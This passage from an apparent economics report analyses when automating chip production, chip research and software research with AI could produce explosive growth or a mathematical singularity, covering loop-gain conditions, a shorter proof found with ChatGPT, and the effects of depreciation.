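They based the cost on Nvidia's H100, then the leading data-centre chip, at about $30,000. They assumed that it could perform 4,000 trillion operations a second, but would run at 40% of that speed for three years and use another $30,000 of energy. This comes to about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. If a digital worker needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is one estimate for the human brain, the cost is about $15,000. Growth of 30% then requires a saving rate of 20%, which many countries have reached.

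The $15,000 is the cost of a year's work, but $\bar{c}$ in the model is the cost of adding a worker to the stock. On the same assumptions, each worker takes up about 0.6 of an H100, which comes to $19,000 of hardware and another $19,000 of energy over three years. The required saving rate becomes 23% if $\bar{c}$ includes only hardware and 38% if it includes energy too. This weakens the conclusion but doesn't overturn it, since Erdil and Besiroglu note that some East Asian countries have saved 40% of output. They also ignore depreciation at first, and say that losses of about 30% a year would double the required saving rate.

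Computing has become cheaper since then. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price halving time of about 2.5 years, which implies a 56% fall over three years. On that trend, the hardware for one digital worker would cost about $8,000 in 2026, or $16,000 with energy if energy costs fell as quickly. The required saving rates would be about 13% and 21%. However, the trend doesn't account for a rush to build digital workers, which would push up the price of chips.

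Other assumptions matter more than the price of an H100. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices if the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, a high-end estimate. Even at the lower 2026 prices, an economy would have to save about 65% of its output to pay for the hardware. Physical work also needs robots, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a state-of-the-art industrial robot costs around $100,000. Buying one for every digital worker would raise the required saving rate to about 80%, although many jobs need no robot and robots would probably get cheaper as production expanded.

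Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers. If computing capacity doubled every seven months, the rate Davidson and colleagues cite for AI computing, that limit would grow about 35-fold in three years, to 3.5 billion. That many digital workers would transform the economy, but the calculation assumes software that is as efficient as the brain and can do whatever an average worker does. Falling chip prices do not provide that software.

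### Better chips for the same money

So far $H$ has been constant. In a fully automated economy, better chips raise the $A$ in $Y = AK$, because the same investment buys more AI labour. AI labour has an exponent of two thirds, so doubling $H$ eventually multiplies $A$ by $2^{2/3}$, or 1.59. In the bottom row of the table, this would raise growth from 15% to about 27% a year, and a second doubling would raise it to 45%.

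Growth therefore starts to accelerate as soon as chip quality rises steadily. If human researchers improve chips at a constant percentage rate, output's growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. If AI does the chip research, the growing stock of chips also speeds up the improvement in quality, which produces a singularity. Even a low $r$ for chip research is enough, because full automation of production already puts the economy on the boundary between steady and accelerating growth, and any lasting effect of research effort on chip quality then makes growth accelerate.

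Chip research can also cause acceleration when production is not automated. Suppose that firms spend a fixed sum $I$ on chips each year, that software does not change, and that AI does all the chip research. The research equation has the same form as for software:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = E^{\lambda} H^{1-\beta}$$

Effort $E$ is proportional to the hardware stock. Once firms have replaced their old chips, the stock is $HI/\delta$, so effort is proportional to $H$ and

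$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \text{constant} \times H^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth accelerates if $\lambda > \beta$, or $r > 1$. The condition is the same as for software, but $r$ now measures the returns to chip research.

Hardware improvements take effect slowly because a better chip design helps only the buyers of new chips, and factories take years to build. Even if factories could switch to each new design immediately, the stock of chips would lag behind the quality of new ones because it would include older chips. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, each doubling of quality would take 43% less time than the one before if the whole stock could adjust at once. Solving the equations for quality and the stock together gives a reduction of only 24% near the singularity. The lag does not change the threshold, which is still $r = 1$.

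### Moore's Law and the returns to chip research

The value of 0.2 for $\beta$ comes from the best-known data on chip research. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by 35% a year. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

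In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers around the world, then dividing the total by the wage of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. It partly adjusts for talent, since a less able researcher earns less and adds less to the total. The measure grew by 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014, while they treated the growth of transistor numbers as constant.

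With $\lambda$ = 1, $\beta$ is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2, and $r$ is 5, so doubling research effort would eventually make chips about 32 times denser. For the American economy, the working paper puts $\beta$ at 3.4, which gives an $r$ of about 0.3, and its estimates of $\beta$ for corn, soybeans and wheat are higher still. Chips have high returns to research even though it takes 18 times the effort to keep up the same percentage growth, because density increased millions of times over the same period. Each doubling therefore made the next one only slightly harder.

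As with software, $r$ does not depend on the choice of $\lambda$, but it depends on what counts as research effort. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, effort rose 8-fold, which implies an $r$ of 7.3. By a broader count, effort rose 26-fold, which implies an $r$ of 4.6. Intel's spending alone rose 347-fold, which implies an $r$ of 2.6, but Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its growth is a poor measure of the industry's. All these values are well above one, and above most of the estimates for software.

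However, $H$ measures computing per unit of money, which can grow more slowly than transistor density because a chip with twice as many transistors can also cost more to make. The 2.5-year halving time for the price of computing corresponds to growth in $H$ of about 28% a year. Dividing this by the growth rate of research effort gives an $r$ of about 4, although the two growth rates come from different periods.

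As with software, the data omit outside effort, such as research in other branches of materials science that leads to better chips. Bloom and colleagues consider this harmless for their argument, since outside help would only hide part of the decline in research productivity. The omission matters more for a growth model, because it makes the returns to chip research look higher than they are.

The bigger doubt is whether past returns will last. Soft Machines' *Eroom’s law strikes again*, a blog post about the same data, argues that exponential growth in research effort is unsustainable and must be a large part of why computing power has been growing more slowly. If density growth fell to 20% a year while effort kept growing by 6.8%, $r$ would be 2.9. Physics also limits how small a transistor can be, which an equation with a constant $\beta$ cannot represent. But AI chips can improve in other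 ways, such as lower numerical precision and designs specialised for one kind of calculation, so $H$ could keep growing after transistors stop shrinking.

Higher returns to research, $r$, would reduce the amount of automation needed for acceleration. If chip research combines only AI and human labour, in Cobb–Douglas form, then only the automated share of effort, $f_H$, responds to better chips, and acceleration requires $f_H > 1/r$. If $r$ is 5, AI would have to do just over a fifth of the research tasks.

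### AI in chip design

AI already does some of this work. The best-documented case is floorplanning, which means deciding where a chip's components go. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to do this by reinforcement learning. They reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or exceeded human designs in power use, performance and area. Google used the method for its own AI accelerators and later named it AlphaChip. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the layouts "superhuman" and reports that they are used in hardware around the world.

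Other researchers have disputed how good the method is. Engineers have long had other software for placing components, so beating a human designer does not settle the matter. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) compares AlphaChip with a commercial program from Cadence and with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less and less often. It tests AlphaChip trained from scratch, starting from the pre-trained version that Google released in August 2024, and starting from a version that the researchers pre-trained themselves. Including the pre-trained versions addresses the objection that a method meant to learn from earlier chips should be tested only after it has done so.

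*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first to treat macro placement as a reinforcement-learning problem, but criticises it for needing too many trials to learn. Good placement must also balance several factors, including wire length, routing space and power delivery. The paper therefore favours learning what makes a good layout from the work of human experts, so its approach still relies on human designers.

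For a growth model, the important comparison is between AlphaChip and older software. If simulated annealing could produce equally good layouts, AlphaChip would add little to $H$, even if it did much better than human designers. Floorplanning is also only one step in designing a chip, so even a large improvement there may not have much effect on how much computing a dollar buys.

OpenAI used AI more broadly in designing Jalapeño, a chip for running trained models that it developed with Broadcom. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, reported a nine-month development cycle, though the companies disclosed few details. According to Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, AI-assisted design let OpenAI cut the typical development time in half. It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from AI without a similar chip designed the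 old way. Halving design time also speeds up the research equation only once, whereas the feedback loop requires the resulting chips to help design the next ones faster still.

### Forethought's odds for each loop

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough probabilities that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. These probabilities apply only if AI has fully automated the relevant work, and they don't account for regulation or other human obstacles.

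| Loop | Probability of acceleration | Forethought's view of $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50% | Around 1, possibly slightly higher |
| Chip technology | About 65% | Comfortably above 1 |
| Chip production | About 80% | Robustly above 1 |

The figure for software rests on estimates of $r$ on both sides of one, with an allowance for limited experimental computing.

For chip technology, Forethought starts from an $r$ of about 5 for all research inputs together. AI would replace only the cognitive labour, so if this makes up 60% of the inputs, $r$ falls to 3. Forethought then roughly doubles it because more computing also lets laboratories train more capable models, and lowers the result to 4 because the easiest discoveries come first. It lowers $r$ further, by an unstated amount, because experts warn that the current kind of chip is approaching fundamental limits. The doubling is the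 most speculative of these steps, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Without it, lowering $r$ by the same proportion would take it from 3 to about 2 before the allowance for physical limits. Most of the doubt therefore lies in that allowance, which is also the hardest step to estimate from past data.

The argument for chip production depends less on research. If robots can build chip factories and more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles how much of both they can build. That gives an $r$ of exactly one, as in the $Y = AK$ economy. Forethought expects robots to improve robot technology at least a little, which would push $r$ above one. Scarce natural resources could push it below one, but Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for scarce raw materials in the past. The 80% estimate therefore rests mostly on the expectation that small improvements will outweigh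 small losses. If the two are nearly equal, growth would accelerate so slowly that it would look exponential for a long time.

The probabilities also don't measure how fast each loop would move. Forethought considers the software loop the least likely to sustain acceleration by itself, but it could move the fastest because it needs no new factories.

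## The condition for blow-up when hardware and software feed each other

Forethought estimates the odds for each loop separately, but all three loops depend on AI labour, so a gain in one speeds up the others. Two loops that would each fade alone can therefore produce a singularity together. The condition for this comes from a more general model in which capital and ideas increase each other.

### Capital and ideas that raise each other

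The model is the third of four examples of explosive growth that Aghion and colleagues give. Firms invest a constant fraction of output in capital $K$, and capital does some of the work in both goods production and research. Humans do the rest, and their number stays constant. With depreciation set to zero and constants left out, capital and technology $A$ change at the rates

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = A^{\sigma} K^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = K^{\lambda f_A} A^{1-\beta}$$

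The new symbol is $\sigma$, the percentage rise in output from 1% more technology. As before, $\alpha$ is the exponent on capital in goods production, $f_A$ is the automated share of research, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ describe the returns to research. The original chapter uses some of the same letters differently:

| Original symbol | Meaning | Symbol here |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Exponent on capital in goods production | $\alpha$ |
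| $\sigma$ | Exponent on technology in goods production | $\sigma$ |
| $\beta$ | Exponent on capital in research | $\lambda f_A$ |
| $\phi$ | Effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones | $1-\beta$ |

In the original symbols, the loop gain is

$$\gamma = \frac{\sigma}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1-\phi}$$

In the symbols used here, the second fraction is $\lambda f_A/\beta$, or $f_A r$, so

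$$\gamma = \frac{\sigma}{1-\alpha}\cdot f_A\, r$$

Growth ends in a singularity if $\gamma > 1$, which can happen without full automation of either sector. In the chapter's illustration, the original $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\phi$ all equal one half, so $\gamma = 2\sigma$ and any $\sigma$ above one half produces a singularity. This result depends on Cobb–Douglas production. If the elasticity of substitution is below one, a singularity requires machines to do every task.

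The two factors of $\gamma$ describe the two halves of the loop. In the illustration with $\sigma = 1$, 1% more technology raises output by 1%, which eventually raises capital by 1%. The extra capital raises output by another 0.5%, which adds another 0.5% to capital, then 0.25%, and so on, until capital is 2% higher, as given by the factor $\sigma/(1-\alpha)$. In research, machines do half the tasks (with $\lambda = 1$) and $r$ is 2, so 2% more capital raises research effort by 1% and eventually raises technology by 2%. Each round of the loop therefore doubles the increase in technology, from 1% to 2% and then 4%. If $\sigma$ were one quarter, each round would halve the increase, to 0.5% and then 0.25%, and all the increases, including the original 1%, would add up to 2%.

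Several earlier results are special cases. If capital does all the research and $\sigma$ is one, the condition $\gamma > 1$ becomes $\alpha + r > 1$, which Erdil and Besiroglu used for an economy with scarce land. If capital produces no goods, so that $\alpha$ is zero, it becomes $r > 1$.

At the other extreme, $\alpha$ approaches one as machines take over goods production, and the first factor grows without limit. Any positive amount of automated research is then enough for a singularity. Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, concluded what the chapter leaves unstated, that in this model AI that can do all the work in both sectors always produces a singularity, however fast ideas get harder to find. Trammell thought this could have been the headline result. The result requires $\alpha$ to be exactly one, but a slightly lower value changes little.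 If land and other fixed resources have an exponent of 0.05, the first factor is still 20 (with $\sigma$ = 1), and $f_A r$ only has to exceed 0.05.

Trammell also considered the case in which machines do all the goods production and a constant number of humans do all the research. Technology then improves ever more slowly in percentage terms, but without limit, which is enough for a Type I explosion. Automating a little of the research therefore turns the Type I explosion into a Type II explosion.

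### An error in the published proof

The published condition was correct, but its proof was flawed. Aghion and colleagues multiplied the growth rates of capital and technology and supposed that technology grows faster, so that the square of its growth rate exceeds the product. Through a chain of inequalities, they then derived that technology's growth rate is greater than $A^{(\gamma-1)/2}$. If that were true, a singularity would follow from the one-variable equation. They added that the same argument works with the roles reversed when capital grows faster.

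The inequality fails in the paper's own example. With $\sigma = 1$, the equations are $dK/dt = A K^{1/2}$ and $dA/dt = K^{1/2} A^{1/2}$. Substituting powers of $T-t$ into both equations shows that, close to a blow-up at date $T$, capital rises like $(T-t)^{-6}$ and technology like $(T-t)^{-4}$. Since capital rises faster and $\gamma$ is 2, the inequality implies that capital's growth rate rises at least as fast as the square root of $K$, but it rises only as the sixth root. The example still has a singularity, but growth accelerates towards it much more gradually than the proof implied.

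Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, credits Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof. Trammell's review, which The Unjournal commissioned and published, reported five mistakes in the chapter beyond five that Aghion and colleagues had already corrected. None of them overturned the main conclusions, though Trammell remarked that they make it harder to trust unchecked results. Aghion and colleagues replied in February 2023 that they agreed with every point in both of The Unjournal's reviews.

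Jones, who co-wrote the chapter, was glad that the correct proof was not trivial but suspected that a cleaner one existed. On 13 December 2025, Jones gave the problem to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which produced the shorter proof below. "I wish I'd come up with this myself back in 2017!" Jones wrote. The prompt included the equations, the definition of $\gamma$ and the statement that a singularity occurs when $\gamma$ exceeds one, so the model had to prove the condition but did not have to discover it.

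### The short proof

The difficulty is that each stock appears on both sides of its own equation. Capital helps to produce more capital, with diminishing returns, and technology affects its own improvement. The proof begins by measuring both stocks on new scales that remove these effects:

$$x = K^{1-\alpha}, \qquad y = A^{\beta}$$

To see what this does, let $\alpha$ be one half and hold technology constant. Capital then grows like the square of time, so its square root grows by the same amount every year. On the new scale the diminishing returns have disappeared. In general, differentiating $x$ gives $(1-\alpha)K^{-\alpha}$ times $dK/dt$, and the factor $K^{-\alpha}$ cancels the $K^{\alpha}$ in the capital equation. The same thing happens to $A$ in the research equation. Apart from constants, what remains is

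$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y^{n}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x^{m}$$

with

$$n = \frac{\sigma}{\beta}, \qquad m = \frac{\lambda f_A}{1-\alpha}$$

Each stock now depends only on the other one, and the product $mn$ is exactly $\gamma$.

Next, the proof reduces the two equations to one. ChatGPT did this by differentiating the second equation again and substituting the first into it. Dividing one equation by the other leads to the same place faster. It gives $x^m\,dx = y^n\,dy$, and integrating both sides gives

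$$\frac{x^{m+1}}{m+1} = \frac{y^{n+1}}{n+1} + \text{constant}$$

Both $x$ and $y$ keep growing, because neither one's speed ever falls. Once they are large, the constant hardly matters, and $x$ is roughly proportional to $y^{(n+1)/(m+1)}$. Putting this into the equation for $y$ shows that, from some point on,

$$\frac{dy}{dt} \ge c\, y^{\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{m(n+1)}{m+1}$$

for some positive number $c$.

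This is the one-variable growth equation, with $\eta$ in place of $1+\varepsilon$. The time $y$ takes to reach infinity is at most the integral of $1/(c\,y^{\eta})$, which is finite when $\eta > 1$. That requires $m(n+1) > m+1$. Subtracting $m$ from both sides leaves $mn > 1$, or $\gamma > 1$, which completes the proof. Since $y$ is a power of $A$, technology becomes infinite at the same time, and so does capital.

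This lower bound proves that a large $\gamma$ causes a blow-up, but it does not rule one out when $\gamma$ is one or less, because $y$ might grow faster than the bound. The relation between $x$ and $y$ is an exact equation, however, so for large $y$ it also gives an upper bound with the same exponent $\eta$. If $\gamma$ is exactly one, $\eta$ is also one and growth approaches an exponential. If $\gamma$ is less than one, both stocks grow like powers of time.

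The proof also gives the strength of the acceleration, since

$$\eta - 1 = \frac{\gamma - 1}{m+1}$$

In the illustration with $\gamma = 2$, $m$ is 1, so $y$ behaves like the solution to the one-variable equation with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. A larger $\gamma$ does not always mean faster acceleration, because $m$ may be larger too.

Jones then asked ChatGPT whether a general principle lay behind the change of scale. ChatGPT identified the capital equation as a Bernoulli equation, for which this substitution is the standard method. If a variable appears in its own growth equation raised to a power $q$ other than one, rewriting the equation in terms of the variable raised to the power $1-q$ removes it from that term. The same substitution can therefore be used in most growth models built from Cobb–Douglas functions, including the one for chips and software.

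### Chips and software

In that model, the two stocks are the hardware stock and software, and chip quality is constant. Let $a$ now stand for the exponent on AI labour in goods production (earlier it was the fraction of output spent on chips), and let $b$ be the exponent on AI labour in software research. A $b$ of one means that AI does all the research. Firms spend a constant fraction of output on chips, ordinary capital and human labour are constant, and depreciation is again zero. Because AI labour is $K_H \times S$, the equations are

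$$\frac{dK_H}{dt} = (K_H S)^{a}, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = (K_H S)^{b\lambda} S^{1-\beta}$$

Collecting the powers of each stock puts them in the same form as Example 3:

$$\frac{dK_H}{dt} = S^{a} K_H^{a}, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = K_H^{b\lambda} S^{1-(\beta - b\lambda)}$$

Comparing the two systems term by term, $\sigma$ and $\alpha$ both become $a$, the exponent on capital in research becomes $b\lambda$, and $\beta$ becomes $\beta - b\lambda$. This last change is the important one. Better software increases the number of AI researchers, which offsets part of the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The loop gain is

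$$\gamma = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{b\lambda}{\beta - b\lambda} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{br}{1-br}$$

As long as $a$ and $br$ are both below one, $\gamma > 1$ means that

$$a \cdot br > (1-a)(1-br) = 1 - a - br + a\cdot br$$

The product $a \cdot br$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$a + br > 1$$

If AI labour rises by 1%, output rises by $a$ percent, which eventually makes the hardware stock $a$ percent larger. Software research also gets $b$ percent more effort, which eventually makes software $br$ percent better. Because AI labour is the product of the hardware and software stocks, their percentage increases add up to $a + br$. If this sum is more than 1%, the initial increase in AI labour eventually produces a larger one.

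Each term alone gives the condition for a single loop. With software constant, a singularity requires $a > 1$, which is impossible under constant returns. With chips constant, it requires $br > 1$, which is the familiar $r > 1$ when AI does all the research. If $br > 1$, the formula for $\gamma$ no longer applies because its denominator is negative, but $a + br > 1$ still holds and the model still reaches a singularity.

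When $r = 1$, about the value that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, an economy with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.95$ has a $\gamma$ of 0.111 × 19, or about 2.1, and a sum of 1.05, so there is a blow-up. An economy with $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.5$ has a $\gamma$ of 0.43 × 1 and a sum of 0.8, so there is no blow-up. The second economy has three times the exponent on AI in goods production, but its stronger chip loop does not make up for having only half of its research automated.

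Neither loop in the first case could produce a singularity by itself. The next table shows the level of software, which starts at one, if both stocks grow by 10% a year at first and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both equal one.

| | Year 20 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ = 0.1, $b$ = 0.95, chips constant | 6.7 | 87 | 3,300 | Never |
| $a$ = 0.1, $b$ = 0.95, chips growing | 44 | 7 million | About 10²⁹ | Year 117 |
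| $a$ = 0.3, $b$ = 0.5, chips constant | 4.0 | 12 | 36 | Never |
| $a$ = 0.3, $b$ = 0.5, chips growing | 6.5 | 55 | 640 | Never |

In the second row, the hardware stock has grown only about 13-fold by year 50. That is enough to make software about 80,000 times better than it would have been with a constant hardware stock, because software research with $br = 0.95$ is so close to sustaining itself. The result is fragile for the same reason, since lowering $b$ from 0.95 to 0.89 would bring the sum to 0.99 and remove the singularity, although software would still improve enormously.

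The dispute over whether $r$ is slightly above or slightly below one matters less under this condition. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.95, from OpenAI's inputs, is too low for a singularity on constant chips. But if AI does all the software research and firms can buy more chips, an $a$ of just over 0.05 is enough to produce one. With an $r$ of 0.5, $a$ would have to exceed 0.5.

These values of $r$ must refer to software measured by the amount of work a chip can do. In Example 3 the scale doesn't matter, because replacing technology by its square would halve $\sigma$, double $r$ and leave $\gamma$ the same. Here the formula $C = K_H \times S$ fixes the scale, so estimates based on training efficiency still need the assumption that Chan and colleagues questioned.

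Holding the stock of ordinary capital constant is one of two simplifications that make a singularity look harder to reach than it would be in a fuller model. If firms also invest in buildings and machines, higher output from AI raises that stock too, which raises output further. With an exponent of one third on ordinary capital, this multiplies the effect of AI on output by 1.5, and the condition becomes $1.5a + br > 1$. The economy with $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.5$ then has a sum of 0.95, just below the threshold of 1.

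The other is that new chips add only AI researchers, when they can also run experiments. On a constant stock of chips, a research process with an exponent of two-thirds on computing and one third on AI labour needed an $r$ above 3 for acceleration. If the chips devoted to experiments grow along with the rest, research effort is proportional to

$$K_H^{2/3}(K_H S)^{1/3} = K_H S^{1/3}$$

The hardware stock now has an exponent of one in research effort, while software's is still one third. The loop gain is

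$$\gamma = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r/3}$$

At $r = 1$ it exceeds one if $a$ is above 0.4, and at $r = 1.5$ if $a$ is above 0.25. A growing supply of chips therefore greatly lowers the required returns to research, but $a$ has to be much larger than when research needs only AI labour. When computing for experiments is scarce, blow-up depends less on software and more on goods production, which has to fund the chips.

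### Many technologies at once

An economy has more than two stocks that reinforce each other, including chip quality, other technologies and ordinary capital. When many feedback loops overlap, multiplying the steps of a single loop no longer gives the condition for blow-up. Proposition 1 of Davidson and colleagues extends the condition to any number of technologies by using a feedback matrix.

A matrix is a table of numbers. Each entry in this one gives the eventual percentage rise in the stock named on the left from a lasting 1% rise in the stock named at the top, counting only the direct effect. For $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.95$ and $r = 1$, the matrix is:

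| | 1% more hardware | 1% better software |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on hardware | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Effect on software | 0.95% | 0.95% |

Suppose both stocks rise by 1%. Adding across each row gives the next round's increases, 0.2% in hardware and 1.9% in software. Feeding these back into the table gives 0.21% and 1.995%, and the round after that gives 0.2205% and 2.095%. The first round changes the ratio between the two increases, but every later round multiplies both by 1.05. That number is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, which is the factor by which each round of feedback multiplies the increases once their ratio is stable. For these two stocks it equals $a + br$.

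The eigenvalue (1.05 in this example) measures one step, in which every stock responds once to every other. The loop gain (2.1) measures a full circuit from software to hardware and back, including the full effect of each stock on its own growth. Both always cross one at the same point, so either can serve as the test, but a $\gamma$ of 2.1 does not imply a wide margin above the threshold.

The largest eigenvalue divides the possible outcomes into three regimes, and population growth affects two of them:

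| Largest eigenvalue | Constant population | Growing population |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | Growth fades, though levels keep rising | Balanced growth |
| Exactly one | Steady exponential growth | Growth accelerates but stays finite |
| Above one | Singularity | Singularity |

Balanced growth in the top row needs a growing population because feedback below the threshold can amplify growth from outside but cannot sustain growth alone. Economists call such models semi-endogenous. The amplification can still be large near the threshold. If goods production and software research each use only AI and human labour, with $a = 0.3$, $b = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, and the human workforce grows by 1% a year, AI labour growth settles at 6% a year, of which 2.5 points come from chips and 3.5 from software. At $a = 0.4$ the rate is 11%. At $a = 0.5$ the eigenvalue reaches one, and no steady rate exists. Fast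 growth is therefore not by itself evidence that an economy has crossed the threshold.

A link between technologies can raise the matrix's largest eigenvalue only if it is part of a closed loop. If better software sped up drug discovery, but better drugs did nothing for software, chips or output, that link would not raise the eigenvalue, however strong it was. A technology with no direct use in AI research can still be part of a loop through the economic channel, if some of the output it adds pays for chips or research.

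The same reasoning can include all three loops that run through AI labour. Let $a$ be 0.1 and $br$ be 0.5, so that chip production and software together contribute 0.6. Suppose AI also does chip research, with an exponent of 0.09. The Moore's Law data imply returns of 5, so 1% more AI labour eventually makes chips 0.45% better, and the same spending then buys 0.45% more capacity. The three effects add up to 1.05, just above the threshold of one. No two of them reach it, so the singularity disappears if any loop is missing. The largest eigenvalue is slightly lower than the sum, at about 1.03, because better chips raise AI labour only after firms buy them.

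## What depreciation and saving change

The short proof that a loop gain above one produces a singularity left out depreciation and assumed that firms always invest the same fraction of output. Allowing for hardware depreciation and ordinary saving behaviour does not move that threshold in the standard models, although both can shift the date of the singularity by decades. Both simplifications needed checking because AI chips lose their value quickly and people who expect to become very rich might stop saving.

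### Why worn-out chips do not prevent a singularity

Depreciation removes a fixed percentage of the hardware stock each year, while the percentage that investment adds rises without limit as a singularity approaches. A 20% annual loss cancels most of the growth when investment adds 25% to the stock, but very little of it when investment adds 500%.

The proof that Jones published makes this argument in its final remark. With depreciation included, the two equations on the rescaled variables $x = K^{1-\alpha}$ and $y = A^{\beta}$ become (again without constants)

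$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y^{n} - d\,x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x^{m}, \qquad d = (1-\alpha)\delta$$

The new term is linear, so doubling $x$ doubles the loss. When $\gamma = mn$ is above one, the feedback between the two stocks grows faster than linearly in $x$ and eventually exceeds the loss.

A substitution makes this precise. Let $\hat{x} = x e^{dt}$, which adds back everything that depreciation has removed. Differentiating $\hat{x}$ cancels the linear term and leaves

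$$\frac{d\hat{x}}{dt} = e^{dt} y^{n}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = e^{-mdt}\,\hat{x}^{m}$$

These are the equations of the original proof with two extra factors. With depreciation of 20%, $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $m$ = 1, the factors stay between 0.90 and 1.11 throughout the first year. Over a short period, depreciation therefore acts like a small change in the constants, and such a change cannot turn a blow-up into steady growth.

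When $\gamma$ exceeds one, depreciation cannot keep the economy from approaching a blow-up, because technology in this model never gets worse and capital never disappears. When $x$ is very small, the loss $dx$ is smaller than the investment $y^n$, so the stock recovers. Technology therefore keeps improving until the blow-up is less than a year away, when the comparison above applies. If $\gamma$ is one or less, there is no blow-up even without depreciation, and losing capital cannot create one.

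### Slower growth and a later singularity

Depreciation matters most when the feedback is exactly linear, because gains and losses are then both proportional to the existing stock. The fully automated economy with $Y = AK$ is such a case, and it grows at the rate $sA - \delta$. The earlier example, which grew by 15% a year with losses of 5%, would not grow at all with losses of 20% and would shrink by 10% a year with losses of 30%. Better technology could end the decline, but $A$ would first have to rise by half, which takes 20 years at 2% a year.

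Above the threshold, depreciation only delays the singularity. In the earlier illustration with $\gamma = 2$, suppose that investment at first adds 25% a year to the capital stock and technology improves by 5% a year. Solving the equations numerically gives these dates:

| Capital lost each year | Net growth of capital at first | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | Year 47 |
| 20% | 5% | Year 65 |
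| 30% | −5% | Year 76 |

In the bottom row, capital shrinks for about three years, until better technology raises investment enough to offset depreciation. The singularity still comes, but 29 years later than without depreciation.

### If software also loses value

An algorithm does not wear out, but it can become less useful. New chips may not suit it, and the people who understood it may leave. If software loses value as well, a high loop gain is no longer enough, because the economy also needs a minimum starting size. The simplest example is

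$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2 - \delta x = x(x-\delta)$$

Before losses, the growth rate of $x$ equals $x$ itself. If $x$ starts above $\delta$, it grows, which widens the gap between gains and losses, and it reaches infinity at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\frac{x_0}{x_0-\delta}$$

If the variable starts below the depreciation rate $\delta$, it shrinks towards zero. With losses of 10% a year, a starting value of 0.2 leads to a singularity after 6.9 years, compared with 5 years without losses. For a starting value of 0.11, the losses delay the singularity from 9 years to 24, and from 0.09 the variable decays towards zero. The equation is the same for all three starting values, so the exponents alone no longer determine whether a singularity occurs.

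With two stocks, let $x$ stand for chips and $y$ for software on the rescaled axes, with loss rates $d_x$ and $d_y$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y^{n} - d_x x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x^{m} - d_y y$$

Neither stock changes if $y^n = d_x x$ and $x^m = d_y y$. Apart from zero, only one pair of values satisfies both conditions, and its chip level is

$$x^* = \left(d_x\, d_y^{\,n}\right)^{1/(\gamma-1)}$$

Small deviations from this rest point follow a linear system whose determinant is $d_x d_y(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma$ is above one, the determinant is negative, so the rest point is a saddle. The economy converges to it only from starting points exactly on a particular curve through the rest point. From one side of that curve the economy decays to zero, and from the other it reaches a singularity. When $\gamma$ is below one, the rest point is stable, and the economy settles there from any positive start.

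The ridge is a curve of combinations of chips and software, so a surplus of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If $m = n = 2$ and chips and software have the same loss rate, an economy with half the rest-point level of chips needs about 44% more than the rest-point level of software to reach a singularity.

The formula for $x^*$ also shows why hardware depreciation alone does not prevent explosive growth. If software does not depreciate, $d_y$ is zero, so the rest point is zero and any positive starting value is on the explosive side of it.

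The models described so far do not include this minimum size. In the equations of Aghion and colleagues, only capital depreciates. Likewise, in *GATE*, a simulation model from the research organisation Epoch AI (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), computing hardware wears out but software efficiency never falls. Leaving out software depreciation probably matters little at present. Software efficiency has been growing about threefold a year, so a loss of a few percent would leave it far above the minimum, provided that AI could sustain that pace without human researchers.

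### How long AI chips last

In their 2026 simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that computing hardware loses 20% of its capacity a year, which implies an average life of five years. *GATE* uses 30%, which implies just over three years. Its figure comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory whose 18,688 graphics chips (GPUs) lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Some of the replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer.

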